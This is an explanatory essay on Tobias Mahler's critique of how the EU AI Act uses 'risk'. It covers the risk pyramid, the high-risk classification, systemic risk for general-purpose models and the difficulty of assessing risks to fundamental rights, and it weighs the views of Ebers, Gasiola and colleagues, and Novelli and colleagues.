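# Tobias Mahler on the meaning of risk, and of risk to fundamental rights, in the EU AI Act

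## Mahler's question and the law he examines

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its draft (the proposal) on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the final text in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. The Act bans a few uses of AI, sets strict conditions for others and barely regulates most AI. EU officials call this a "risk-based approach" because the rules are meant to become stricter as the risk rises. The risks include physical injury and harm to fundamental rights, meaning the rights in the EU Charter, such as non-discrimination, privacy and a fair trial.

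Tobias Mahler, a law professor at the University of Oslo and deputy director of its Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law, doubts that the Act contains a single approach to risk. His work on risk began long before the Act. *Defining Legal Risk* (2007) compared definitions of "legal risk" in corporate and financial risk management, found that they differed widely and proposed a new one.

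He has since asked a similar question about the AI Act twice. *Between Risk Management and Proportionality* (Mahler 2022) examines the proposal. The manuscript is dated 30 September 2021, but the *Nordic Yearbook of Law and Informatics* published it in March 2022, so some authors cite it as 2021 and others as 2022. *Risk Narrative* (2025) examines the final law. This chapter began as a talk at a 2024 conference in Trier and appeared in August 2025 in the conference volume, *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues. It therefore describes the Act as it stood before Parliament and the Council amended it in July 2026.

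Mahler counted 344 occurrences of the word "risk" in the proposal and 776 in the final Act. Only the later count includes the annexes, so the two figures do not measure growth. Many parts of the law concern risk in some sense, but its drafters call only one thing the "clearly defined risk-based approach". In 2021 Mahler set out to distinguish that approach from the law's other uses of risk and to find out whether the concept has a consistent meaning across them.

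### How the Act sorts AI

By the European Commission's count, Article 5 prohibits nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The newest prohibition, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

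High-risk AI systems, the next category, are subject to most of the Act's detailed requirements. Article 6 sets out two routes into this category. The first covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under an EU product law listed in Annex I, if that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, judging creditworthiness and examining visa applications. A provider, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, can take an Annex III system out of the category if it poses no "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system. This exception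 does not apply to systems that profile people.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and documentation, make human oversight possible and reach a high level of accuracy and security. Under the 2026 amendment, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 50 sets lighter transparency duties. People who talk to a chatbot should be told that it is a machine, and deepfakes need a label. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, is almost free of rules. The Commission says that no rules apply, but Article 4 requires providers and deployers (the organisations that use AI systems in their work) to attend to their staff's AI literacy, whatever the system. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Parliament and the Council's amending law of July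 2026, softened this duty without removing it.

Chapter V deals instead with general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many systems. All providers of these models have duties concerning matters such as transparency and copyright. Providers whose models present "systemic risk" must also test them, including by simulated attack, and reduce the risks they find. The proposal had no such chapter; Parliament and the Council added it during the negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

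### The pyramid and the two distinctions in the text

Officials usually explain this with a picture. When the Commission presented its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), it named four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Pyramid of risks* (2021) shows the same four levels as a pyramid, with the prohibited systems at the top and the many unregulated ones at the base.

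Mahler traces the origins of the Act's risk pyramid. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 had divided AI systems only into "high risk" and the rest. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body, had drawn a pyramid with several levels, and he thinks it may have influenced the EU's version. He also sees a likeness to the risk matrix, a coloured grid on which risk managers plot the probability of a harm against its severity. When the grid is turned on its side, its green, yellow and red fields form something like a pyramid. This resemblance makes the Act appear to follow a scientific method. Mahler compares the pyramid to a "graphical user interface" for the law, and he grants that it helps people who will never read the articles.

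Mahler finds that the articles of the final text make only two distinctions based on risk, which are whether an AI system is high-risk and whether a general-purpose model presents systemic risk. The other levels are not legal categories under the names used in the pyramid.

| In the pyramid | Place in the Act | Term in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Article 5 | Prohibited AI practices |
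| High risk | Article 6, Annexes I and III | High-risk AI systems |
| Limited risk | Article 50 | "Certain AI systems" with transparency duties |
| Minimal risk | No separate category | None |
| Outside the four levels | Chapter V | General-purpose AI models, with or without systemic risk |

The prohibitions show the gap most clearly. Article 5 lists forbidden practices but gives no general test for when a risk becomes unacceptable. Even Recital 26, part of the statement of reasons that precedes the articles, uses "unacceptable" to describe practices, not a level of risk. Mahler seems to have taken a firmer position on this since his 2022 paper, in which he still described the proposal in the pyramid's terms, with unacceptable risks at the top.

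The two remaining distinctions do not form a single scale either. A general-purpose model does not rank above or below a high-risk system, because it has no single intended purpose to rank it by. It may end up in a spam filter or a tool for screening job applicants. Some later versions of the pyramid put such models in a grey layer underneath, with arrows leading up to the coloured ones. Mahler observes that this layer differs from the others in type, not in degree of risk. The European Parliamentary Research Service now makes much the same distinction, writing that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

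The rules do broadly get lighter from the top of the pyramid to the bottom, which a defender could say matters more than the names of the levels. But the pyramid can also mislead on substance. Its levels look mutually exclusive, yet an emotion recognition system that escapes the ban is high-risk under Annex III and also subject to a transparency duty under Article 50. Lawyers do take the levels for law. In *Data Governance under the AI Act*, the chapter after Mahler's in the Trier volume, Ossmann-Magiera and Markschies (2025) write that the regulation establishes four risk categories. The Commission also still lists four levels of risk on its website, although it has renamed "limited risk" as "transparency risk", which is closer to what Article 50 is about.

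### Why the proposal had risk levels

Mahler's explanation starts from the proposal's broad definition of AI. If every rule had applied to everything within that definition, the maker of a routine program would have had the same duties as the maker of a system that decides who gets a loan. Mahler thinks the Commission needed to avoid such blanket regulation because it might have placed excessive obligations on producers and users and held back socially useful and profitable AI. In the chapter, he adds that from the start of the drafting there were worries that heavy rules would weaken European developers against competitors in the United States and China, and that compliance work on harmless applications would be wasted.

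The drafters kept the broad definition and used risk levels to decide which systems the heavy duties would apply to. On this account, the levels limit the scope of those duties to secure legislative proportionality, the EU principle that a law must not go further than its aim requires. Mahler calls the result paradoxical, because anyone who hears of a "risk-based approach" will assume its main purpose is to manage risk.

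The explanatory memorandum to the proposal fits Mahler's thesis but is weak evidence on its own. In it, the Commission argued that the law was proportionate "since it follows a risk-based approach" and creates burdens only where an AI system is likely to pose high risks. The Commission has to defend the proportionality of every law it proposes, so it will naturally present the features of a draft in that light. Recital 26 of the final Act is stronger evidence, because it introduces the risk-based approach itself as the way to obtain "a proportionate and effective set of binding rules". Even that recital pairs proportionality with effectiveness, which presumably means success in reducing harm.

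The best support for Mahler's reading dates from after his chapter. On the product route, the status of an AI system often depends on whether it is a "safety component". In the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and the Council narrowed that term, reasoning that the old definition could extend the high-risk class "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". A system that serves only convenience, user assistance or better performance no longer counts. The legislators thus invoke the risk-based approach to take systems out of the strict regime, which is the function Mahler had ascribed to it five years earlier. But their reasoning still rests on a judgement about danger, since the AI that remains in the class is AI that could harm people's health and safety or their property, so proportionality and risk control are harder to separate than the word "paradoxical" suggests.

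### Risk regulation and risk-based regulation

Mahler states his thesis more exactly using two terms from regulatory theory. *Risk regulation* covers any rules that aim to control or reduce a risk. *Risk-based regulation*, in the current sense that he takes from the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Sofia Ranchordás, means rules whose content and strictness vary with how risky the regulated activity appears to be. A law that requires seat belts in every car is risk regulation but isn't risk-based, because it sets the same requirement regardless of risk. Earlier writers used "risk-based regulation" more narrowly, to describe inspectors and agencies concentrating on the most dangerous cases. The Act also leaves the authorities that supervise the market some room to do this, but Mahler would call that risk-based enforcement.

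The AI Act as a whole is risk regulation because its stated aims include protection against the harmful effects of AI systems. Its sorting of systems into classes is risk-based regulation. A recruitment tool in the high-risk class may become safer if the provider carries out the resulting duties well, but the classification alone does not make it safer.

This distinction is limited because the classes determine who must manage risk. If a dangerous use is missing from Annex III, it may escape the main requirements, and the classification then affects how much harm occurs. Mahler allows for this, since he claims only that the classes do not reduce risk *directly* and that risk control is not their *primary* aim.

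He illustrates the point with road vehicles. A legislator could declare that heavy military tanks pose an "unacceptable risk" and ban them from civilian use. Cars would be "high-risk" and need registration and safety checks. Electric scooters would be "limited risk", with a few specific rules, such as on parking in pedestrian areas, and bicycles would be "minimal risk", with hardly any oversight. Nobody describes traffic law like this, although the description would fit. Lawmakers write different rules for different vehicles, much as EU data protection law has stricter rules for sensitive kinds of personal data without calling them "high-risk data". The EU's Machinery Regulation also lists machines that need closer scrutiny but avoids the label, apparently so as not to stigmatise the products. Mahler infers that a law can do without risk levels, and that the Act could have used a neutral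 label such as "Category A systems".

The example shows that the label is dispensable, but not that a legislator could avoid judging danger. The order from tank to bicycle seems obvious only because people have long experience of all four vehicles, and they have much less experience of AI in recruitment or border control. Mahler thinks the term "high-risk AI system" does harm because readers may well assume that somebody has measured the risk. Still, in the chapter he calls the attempt to make the law's burdens proportionate commendable.

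If the levels mainly distribute duties, the provider of a high-risk system still has to find out what those duties involve. It has to know what "risk" means in the articles that require it to identify and reduce risks, and whether the word means the same thing there as in "high-risk". It has to assess risks to fundamental rights under a law modelled on product safety, using methods that engineers developed for machines and that may not suit rights. And since no system is free of risk, either the legislator, the provider, or the private bodies that write technical standards must settle the details, including how much remaining risk is acceptable.

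## What "risk" means in the proposal and in the final Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not define "risk". Its Article 3 defined more than forty other terms, but providers that had to identify and reduce the risks of their systems had to look elsewhere for a definition. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Schuett (2022) used the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writers of safety standards, which defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Schuett thought this was a natural choice because the guide's risk management process closely resembled the one in Article 9 of the proposal. He also warned that there were other definitions and referred readers to Mahler's first paper for them. ISO 31000, a standard on risk management in organisations, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Under that definition, a recruitment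 firm could treat a fine for discrimination as its risk and ignore the harm to the rejected applicant.

The Commission's 2021 proposal gave providers no definition of risk, but it did give one to the authorities that check systems already on the market. Article 65 of the proposal, now Article 79 of the Act, took the idea of a product "presenting a risk" from the Market Surveillance Regulation, (EU) 2019/1020, which governs how national authorities check products on sale. Under that regulation, a product presents a risk if it could damage health, safety or another protected public interest more than is reasonable and acceptable, given its intended purpose and foreseeable use. For AI, the Commission limited the protected interests to health, safety and fundamental rights.

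According to Schuett, the Council's 2022 drafts under the French and Czech presidencies narrowed the provider's task under Article 9 to the risks most likely to arise for health, safety and fundamental rights when the system is used for its intended purpose. They also excluded any risk that the provider could not reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information. Schuett reports no definition of "risk" among these changes. The Council's agreed position of December 2022 used "significant risk" to exclude minor uses from the high-risk class, but did not define the phrase.

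The Act takes its definition of "risk" word for word from Parliament's negotiating text of June 2023, which is available in Digital Policy Alert's database. That text also defined "significant risk" as a risk that is significant because of its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and its ability to affect an individual, many people or a particular group. The negotiators dropped this second definition.

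Article 3 of the final Act defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm ...". Mahler's chapter in the volume by Raue and colleagues shortens the opening words to "the probability of an occurrence". This small difference matters because a system that often malfunctions without hurting anyone has a high probability of an occurrence but a low probability of harm, and the Act's definition uses only the second of these probabilities.

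The wording comes from product safety and matches the ISO guide almost exactly. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Risk* records similar wording in the General Product Safety Regulation of May 2023, which refers to the probability of "a hazard causing harm" and the degree of its severity.

### What the definition settles and leaves open

Article 3(2) defines risk in terms of harm, not missed business objectives. A provider has to consider both how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, so it cannot call a risk small merely because the harm is rare or merely because it is mild. The definition does not include benefits. Saving a hospital time does not make an AI system less risky, although the time saved may matter in deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

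The Act does not define harm. A recital in Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), a law firm's copy of the compromise text, described it as "material or immaterial, including physical, psychological, societal or economic", and the final Act kept this sentence in Recital 5. The description covers nearly every kind of harm but gives providers no way to compare one kind with another, such as a broken arm with a lost job.

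The definition also does not specify how the provider should combine probability with severity, or whose probability to use. Suppose a tool screens a million job applications and wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand. The risk to any single applicant looks low, but about a thousand people lose their chance of a job. If most of them belong to the same ethnic group, many people would consider the risk worse still. Parliament's definition of "significant risk" would have required a provider to consider the effect on a particular group. It had no threshold either, and it was partly circular, but it named factors that Article 3(2) leaves out.

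The missing definition matters most in Article 6(3), the exception for Annex III systems that pose no "significant risk of harm", because the provider itself decides whether the exception applies. The article gives the provider some guidance by listing four situations in which it applies, such as when a system only prepares a human assessment. But these situations describe the system's part in a decision, so the test of significant risk hardly uses the Act's definition of risk, which is based on the probability and severity of harm.

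The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, changed other definitions in the AI Act but not that of "risk". A recital repeats that exempt systems pose no "significant risk of harm" without explaining what makes a risk significant.

### One system, several levels of risk

Mahler asks what the risk level of a given AI system is, and finds that the Act allows several answers at once. A system that ranks job applications, for example, is high-risk under Article 6 before anyone has examined it, because recruitment is on the Annex III list. A listed system is high-risk unless the exception applies. Mahler reverses this rule when he writes that a provider may put a system in this class because it poses a "significant risk".

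Before selling the tool, the provider has to reduce the residual risk, which remains after protective measures, until it is "acceptable" under Article 9(5). Mahler supposes that this means low or moderate in practice. The tool is still classified as high-risk even though its residual risk is acceptable. Later, a market surveillance authority may find that the tool "presents a risk" under Article 79 and order the provider to change it. Article 82 allows the authority to intervene even if the tool meets every requirement in the Act. Regulation 2019/1020 uses another term, "serious risk", for dangers that call for rapid intervention, and this term doesn't correspond to any class in the AI Act.

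Mahler calls the result a "risk-regulatory cacophony", meaning that the law combines several partly inconsistent ways of framing risk, so legislators, authorities, providers and the people affected do not all mean the same thing by the word. In his view, nobody could set a system's risk level permanently, because it depends on who is judging and on where and how people use the system.

One could object that these judgments do not contradict each other. A hospital may class heart surgery as high-risk, judge a particular operation acceptable after taking precautions, and still stop it when the patient's condition changes. Similarly, the legislators who put recruitment on the high-risk list judged a whole type of use, without regard to any one provider's safeguards. The provider judges one product with its safeguards in place, and the authority judges that product again once it is in use. Their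 answers can differ without anyone being wrong. Mahler comes close to accepting this, since he attributes the differences to the positions of the people who judge.

I think the objection succeeds for "high-risk" and "acceptable", because the first describes a class and the second a product. It is weaker for Articles 9 and 79, where the provider and the authority judge much the same thing. Under the Market Surveillance Regulation, a system "presents a risk" only if the danger exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable, although Mahler writes that no threshold is defined. The provider has also had to decide whether the risk is acceptable, so without a common scale, the authority may reject a risk that the provider accepted on the same facts.

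The provider and the authority do not have to consider the same risks. The Council's limit remains in Article 9(3), so the provider need only deal with risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Article 79 contains no such limit. Suppose the recruitment tool does harm mainly because employers follow its rankings blindly, and neither a redesign nor better instructions would help much. The provider could then leave that risk out of its assessment, while the authority could act on it.

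The neutral label that Mahler favours would make readers less likely to mistake membership of the high-risk class for a finding about a particular product, or to assume that the very different technologies in the class are equally dangerous. It would have few drawbacks, although a job applicant could not tell from "Category A" why the law covers a hiring tool. It would not resolve the possible conflict between provider and authority, because that conflict is about what is acceptable.

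### The missing method behind the high-risk list

Someone had to decide which uses belong in the class, whatever its name. According to the Commission's impact assessment, scenarios assessed for risk informed the choice. Mahler points out that the Commission gave no formal risk tables or estimates of probability and severity, which a structured risk assessment would normally include. He concludes that the list resulted more from political negotiation than from technical evaluation.

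Article 7 is the closest the Act comes to a method for assessing risk. It lists what the Commission must consider before adding a use to Annex III, including how widely people use the system, what harm it has already caused, how far those affected depend on its output and how easily they can correct the result. The list also includes the intensity of the harm and its effect on particular groups, which Parliament had wanted in the definition of "significant risk". Mahler grants that these considerations are relevant, but the article assigns them no weights, and an outsider could not use them to check a claim that one use is riskier than another.

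Under Article 7, the Commission may add a use only if its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already on the list. This creates a further difficulty because nobody has published a measurement of the risks posed by the original uses.

Elsewhere, EU product law does have official criteria for assessing the level of risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) adds them to the General Product Safety Regulation, alongside rules for Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Act's legislators, because an official who assesses a faulty toaster has one product to examine and perhaps some accident reports, whereas they had to judge whole fields of use, some of which had hardly begun.

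The legal scholar Lilian Edwards, whom Mahler cites, had already made this criticism in March 2022, in an opinion on the proposal written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. She argued that no externally reviewable criteria justified the categories and that they were better regarded as political compromises. Mahler agrees about the facts but judges them less harshly. He describes the list as a mixture of precaution, values and compromise, and considers these legitimate grounds for a law, but he objects that they are not what a reader expects from a "clearly defined risk-based approach".

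### Ebers's remedy and Mahler's doubt

Martin Ebers, another legal scholar whom Mahler discusses, denies that the Act is "truly risk-based". He argues that a risk-based law must weigh the benefits of an activity against its dangers, because people take risks to gain something. His example is an opaque medical AI system that may diagnose more accurately than one doctors can inspect. EU law on medical devices allows a manufacturer to justify a risk by a larger benefit, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act does. He concedes that Article 7 requires the Commission to consider benefits when it adds to the list of high-risk systems, but he wants benefits to be a separate criterion rather than one factor among many.

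Ebers also finds little evidence behind the categories. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations, which used closed questions and suggested answers, and admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the Council then added more uses with little or no explanation. Ebers draws here on Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), who concluded in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* that regulators had shown little interest in statistics on the harmful features of AI systems.

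These points support the charge that the list lacks a published method, but they do not show that the list is wrong. If the legislators had waited for good statistics on AI in border control, many of the people in those statistics would already have been harmed. The legislators could still have published their reasons for each choice. That would have required less than a table of probabilities and met much of what Edwards asked for.

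Ebers's third complaint is that the categories are closed. Because the law attaches duties to a list of typical uses, it can cover a tool that only finds duplicates in a dataset, unless the provider documents that an exception applies. A health application that does not meet the definition of a medical device, however, may pose many risks and be subject to almost no duties. He adds that autonomous weapons, among the most dangerous uses, fall outside the Act. This last example is weaker than the others, because the drafters justified the exclusion of military AI mainly by the member states' responsibility for security and defence, not by any view that weapons are safe.

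Ebers still thinks the Act can be repaired without a new law. The Commission can issue guidelines on how to classify systems. It can also adopt delegated acts, which are binding rules that change specified details of a law, to add, change or remove uses in Annex III and to revise the conditions of the exception in Article 6(3). Ebers argues that the Commission should base such decisions on evidence and a published methodology, and that Recital 26 and the principle of proportionality require it to take a genuinely risk-based approach.

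Ebers measures the Act against an ideal of risk-based regulation and wants it to follow that ideal more closely, whereas Mahler doubts that the Act contains a single approach that anyone could complete. Better evidence might show that some use does not belong in Annex III, but it would not make "high-risk" in Article 6 mean the same as "presents a risk" in Article 79. Mahler also considers the risk framing optional, so a legislator could keep the same list and defend it openly as a choice of values instead of calling it a scale of risk. The two proposals are compatible, since Ebers's would improve the choice of which systems count as high-risk and Mahler's would clarify what that choice means.

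### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Both authors think general-purpose AI models, which have no single intended purpose, fit the scheme badly. Mahler thinks the drafters of Chapter V abandoned the proposal's assumption that AI is a single kind of object that a law can divide by risk alone.

The Act describes "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the most capable models, with a significant impact on the EU market because of their reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Ebers argues that this has little to do with the definition of risk in Article 3(2), since it concerns the scale of an impact and not the probability of a particular harm. This perhaps overstates the difference, because the description still begins with "a risk", and an effect can be foreseeable only if it has some likelihood. But probability and severity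 have almost no bearing on whether a model is classified as having systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic).

This is a rare case in which the Act ties a risk class to a number, here a measure of computing power. Ebers objects that smaller models can be just as dangerous, and that the context of use and the quality of training matter too. He attributes the figure mainly to France and Germany, which lobbied to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below the threshold. An advantage of the threshold is that a developer can count operations before anyone knows what customers will do with the model, and an official can check the count. Annex III provides no comparable figure to check. The Commission can change the threshold or add other indicators by delegated act.

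Mahler finds the provider's duties for such a model under Article 55 similar to those Article 9 sets for high-risk systems, except that no intended purpose limits the search for risks. Ebers complained in 2024 that providers had no guidance on which risks to look for. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code of July 2025, has since partly answered him by naming four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. So a provider may have to study the danger of a biological weapon, while a company that builds a recruitment tool on the same model studies the danger of unfair rejection. The Act calls both "risk" but gives no scale for comparing them.

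## Whether risks to fundamental rights can be assessed like safety risks

The maker of a surgical robot and the maker of a recruitment tool both have to assess risk as the probability and severity of harm. Mahler doubts that this definition suits both equally well. It comes from a branch of law that deals with injuries, whereas a recruitment tool mainly threatens rights.

Mahler starts with product safety law in his chapter in the volume by Raue and colleagues. Lawmakers developed this law to stop machinery, toys, lifts and similar products from hurting people. It is preventive and technical. Manufacturers follow safety standards before they sell a product, and more than a thousand standards cover machinery alone. The approach assumes that engineers can identify a danger and estimate its size, often from data on earlier accidents.

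Fundamental rights law protects dignity, autonomy and freedom against interference by the state or by private parties. Lawyers in this field do not usually calculate the probability or severity of harm. They ask whether a decision was fair and transparent and who is accountable for it, and they resolve conflicts by argument and balancing. Even the EU's data protection authorities, writing about risk in 2014, described it as a "potential negative impact" on a person's rights, freedoms and interests, which Mahler considers a softer, more qualitative idea.

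The AI Act uses the word "risk", with its product safety definition, to connect product safety with fundamental rights. Mahler calls the link challenging because the two fields rest on different assumptions, but he does not say it must fail. He credits the word with extending product safety law to bias, discrimination and human autonomy.

He also says the EU could instead have turned ethical principles for AI into binding legal ones, as the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, did in its Framework Convention on AI. That would not have avoided the problem altogether, since the convention also calls for risk management. But the convention combines risk management with remedies and procedural safeguards for the people affected.

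The contrast between the two fields is less sharp than Mahler makes it. Safety engineers also make value judgements, such as whether a lost finger is worse than a scarred face, and courts have long accepted statistics as evidence of indirect discrimination. The harder difference is what counts as harm. An interference with a right is a violation only if nothing justifies it, whereas a broken leg is an injury whatever the reason for it. An airline may have good grounds to ask its pilots for medical records, while a bookshop that asks the same of its cashiers probably does not. Regulators of older technologies could at least try to have experts estimate a danger before politicians decided whether to accept it. With rights, part of the judgement about what is acceptable has to come first, because nobody can count violations without deciding which interferences are justified.

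### A robot and a recruitment tool

Mahler gives an AI-driven surgical robot as an example of a safety risk. To take invented numbers, suppose surgeons use it in 10,000 operations and it injures 20 patients, one of them fatally. The risk of injury is 0.2 per cent per operation, and the risk of death 0.01 per cent. If the provider changes the software and the next 10,000 operations produce only eight injuries, the robot has probably become safer. Doctors can agree on what happened and to whom, even if they disagree about whether nerve damage is worse than a second operation.

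Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 equally qualified men apply to an employer. A recruitment tool ranks them, and the employer interviews the top 100 and hires ten. A fair ranking would put about 50 women on the interview list. This tool deducts points from every woman's score, so only 40 women get an interview, and the employer hires four women instead of five.

| Event counted | Women affected | Probability for each woman |
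|---|---|---|
| The tool lowers her score because of her sex | 1,000 | 100% |
| She loses an interview | 10 | 1% |
| She loses a job | 1 | 0.1% |

The provider could report any of these figures truthfully. It could also treat the whole recruitment round as the unit, and the probability that at least one woman loses an interview because of the tool would then be close to 100 per cent.

The result also depends on whose harm the provider counts. If it adds up the interviews of all 2,000 applicants, it finds no loss, because ten men gain the interviews that ten women lose. A discrimination lawyer would reject that sum, because women as a group lose a fifth of the interviews they would have had. If many employers use the same tool, some women may miss interviews repeatedly without any single employer noticing.

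Severity raises a similar problem. In money terms, a lost interview is worth only a one-in-ten chance of a job. Someone who regards unequal treatment as an attack on dignity would call it serious even for a woman who had no hope of an interview. If the provider grades severity from 1 to 4 and multiplies the grade by the probability, a lost interview graded 1 gives a risk of 0.01. A lowered score graded 4 gives a risk of 4, which is 400 times as high for the same tool and data. The multiplication is doubtful anyway, because grade 4 is worse than grade 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

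Counting is still useful here, because without the figures of 40 and 60 the employer might never suspect a problem with the tool. But the figures are only evidence in an argument about equal treatment, which someone still has to make.

### Balancing and "severity first"

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) give the fullest reply to such doubts in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. They cite Mahler's first paper for the technical origin of the Act's definition and count him among the scholars who question whether anyone can quantify harm to rights. They themselves think quantification is compatible with protecting rights, provided it uses the right method.

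They read the Act's risk classes as the result of two rounds of balancing. The first weighs the possible harm to rights, health and safety against the AI system's purpose, which gives the risk the system would pose without regulation. The second weighs the reduction in risk from a rule against the burden on providers, deployers and regulators. If the risk is excessive, the legislator bans the practice. If rules can reduce the risk to an acceptable level with a reasonable burden, the system is high-risk. If the burden would outweigh the reduction in risk, the legislator does not impose the rules. Their main example is emotion recognition at work, which the Act generally prohibits but permits for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion is the same in both cases, so they infer that the purpose explains the different treatment.

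Gasiola and colleagues then ask what it means to "combine" probability and severity. The simplest method, expected risk, multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results. They think this is inadequate because it can hide a rare catastrophe. On an invented scale, a harm of severity 1,000 with a probability of one in 10,000 scores 0.1, the same as a trivial harm of severity 1 with a probability of one in ten.

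They prefer to combine the balancing with a "severity-first" method. An assessor first asks how severe a harm would be, sets a severity threshold, and considers probability only for systems above it. An assessor who began with probability would select different systems. They find this order in the Act. For example, the ban on police use of real-time facial recognition in public places has exceptions but does not depend on how probable harm is.

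On this account, severity can be assessed without giving it a monetary value. In its impact assessment for the proposal, the Commission said it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Courts sometimes put a monetary value on them, and one EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent to a third country. But for most rights, Gasiola and colleagues suggest a ranking. When a court decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case, it reveals an order of importance, and many such decisions could support a rough scale of severity.

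This is a good answer to the claim that rights reasoning cannot produce a scale, but a weaker one to Mahler, who says that rights lawyers reason by argument and balancing. The proposed scale is built from the results of that reasoning, so the numbers come after the legal judgement and cannot replace it. The framework also makes a system's purpose part of its risk, although Article 3(2) does not mention purpose. The exception for medical emotion recognition could just as well mean that the legislators accepted a high risk because the purpose was good.

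The severity-first method has a gap too, because it can miss harm that accumulates. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a single social media post may hardly affect a user's mental health, while thousands of posts together may do real damage. An assessor who graded each post separately would dismiss the risk at the first step. The method works only if the assessor has already decided to grade the accumulated harm, so the result again depends on which event the assessor chooses.

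They recognise that such choices invite abuse, which they call "risk hacking". A provider can define the event in whichever way gives the lowest probability. It can also collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Since the Act leaves much of the assessment to companies that gain from a low result, they warn against letting those companies choose the method as well. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. The provider of the recruitment tool would then have to report all three rows of the table, and readers could see how much the estimate depends on the interpretation. Assessing severity first would also help, because a provider could not escape scrutiny with the figure of 0.1 per cent once unequal treatment counted as severe. But the provider could still grade the harm as one missed interview, so somebody else would have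 to set the severity scale.

### Scenarios and a formula for proportionality

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, had earlier proposed a more detailed method, based on drafts of the Act. They also cite Mahler, but only his 2007 paper on legal risk, not his paper on the proposal. They use the 2007 paper to support their view that the risk in the Act is legal in nature because it concerns violations of norms.

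Their method borrows from research on climate change. The assessor builds a specific scenario rather than assessing a type of AI in general. Each scenario has four elements: the hazard, the people and values exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the existing measures that reduce the danger. Their example is a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The hazards include outdated data and a model that nobody can inspect. Defendants may be more vulnerable because of poverty or ethnicity, or because judges do not understand the software. A rule against using postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity, is an existing safeguard. The assessor also considers how these factors interact, since biased data do more damage when nobody can inspect the model and spot the error. The assessor then uses a risk matrix to place the scenario in one of the four levels of the pyramid.

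The second stage tests whether that level is proportionate, using a simplified version of a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

W = (I × A) / (C × B)

Here I is how strongly the legal restrictions interfere with the aim the system serves, and A is that aim's general importance. C is how important it is to protect the competing right in this case, and B is that right's general importance. Each is scored 1, 2, 4 or 16. In the example, a ban on the system scores 16 for interference with public safety, which has an importance of 4. The competing principle, that courts punish people only for their own guilt, scores 4 on both counts. The result is 64 divided by 16, or 4. Novelli and colleagues accept results between 1 and 4, so the ban passes the test.

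The ban only just passes as proportionate. If the assessor gives the protection of the guilt principle a 2 instead of a 4, the result is 8 and the ban becomes disproportionate. The formula gives no way to choose between 2 and 4. Novelli and colleagues concede that nobody can set binding values for EU rights in advance. They say they use numbers for clarity and that non-numerical comparisons would also work.

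The scenario stage seems more useful than the formula. The provider of the recruitment tool would have to write down that its training data come from years when the employer hired mostly men, that recruiters tend to trust a ranking, and that a rejected woman will rarely learn why. A court or an equality body could examine these facts. The formula adds little to them and may make an argument about values look like a measurement.

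Both methods also need data that may not exist. Grozdanovski and De Cooman found that regulators showed little interest in statistics on harmful AI, which suggests that figures on harm to rights may be scarce partly because few people have collected them. Better records would help with the recruitment tool, where an auditor can compare scores for men and women, but they would not show which of the three probabilities is the right one.

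### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The Act contains one procedure designed specifically for rights, the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Mahler briefly mentions it as an impact assessment for certain deployers, but his footnote cites Article 26, which contains other duties of deployers.

Article 27, as adopted in 2024, applies to public bodies and private organisations providing public services when they deploy Annex III systems. It also applies to companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Before first using a system, the deployer must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups of people the system may affect and what specific risks of harm they face. The deployer must also explain how people will oversee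 the system and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results.

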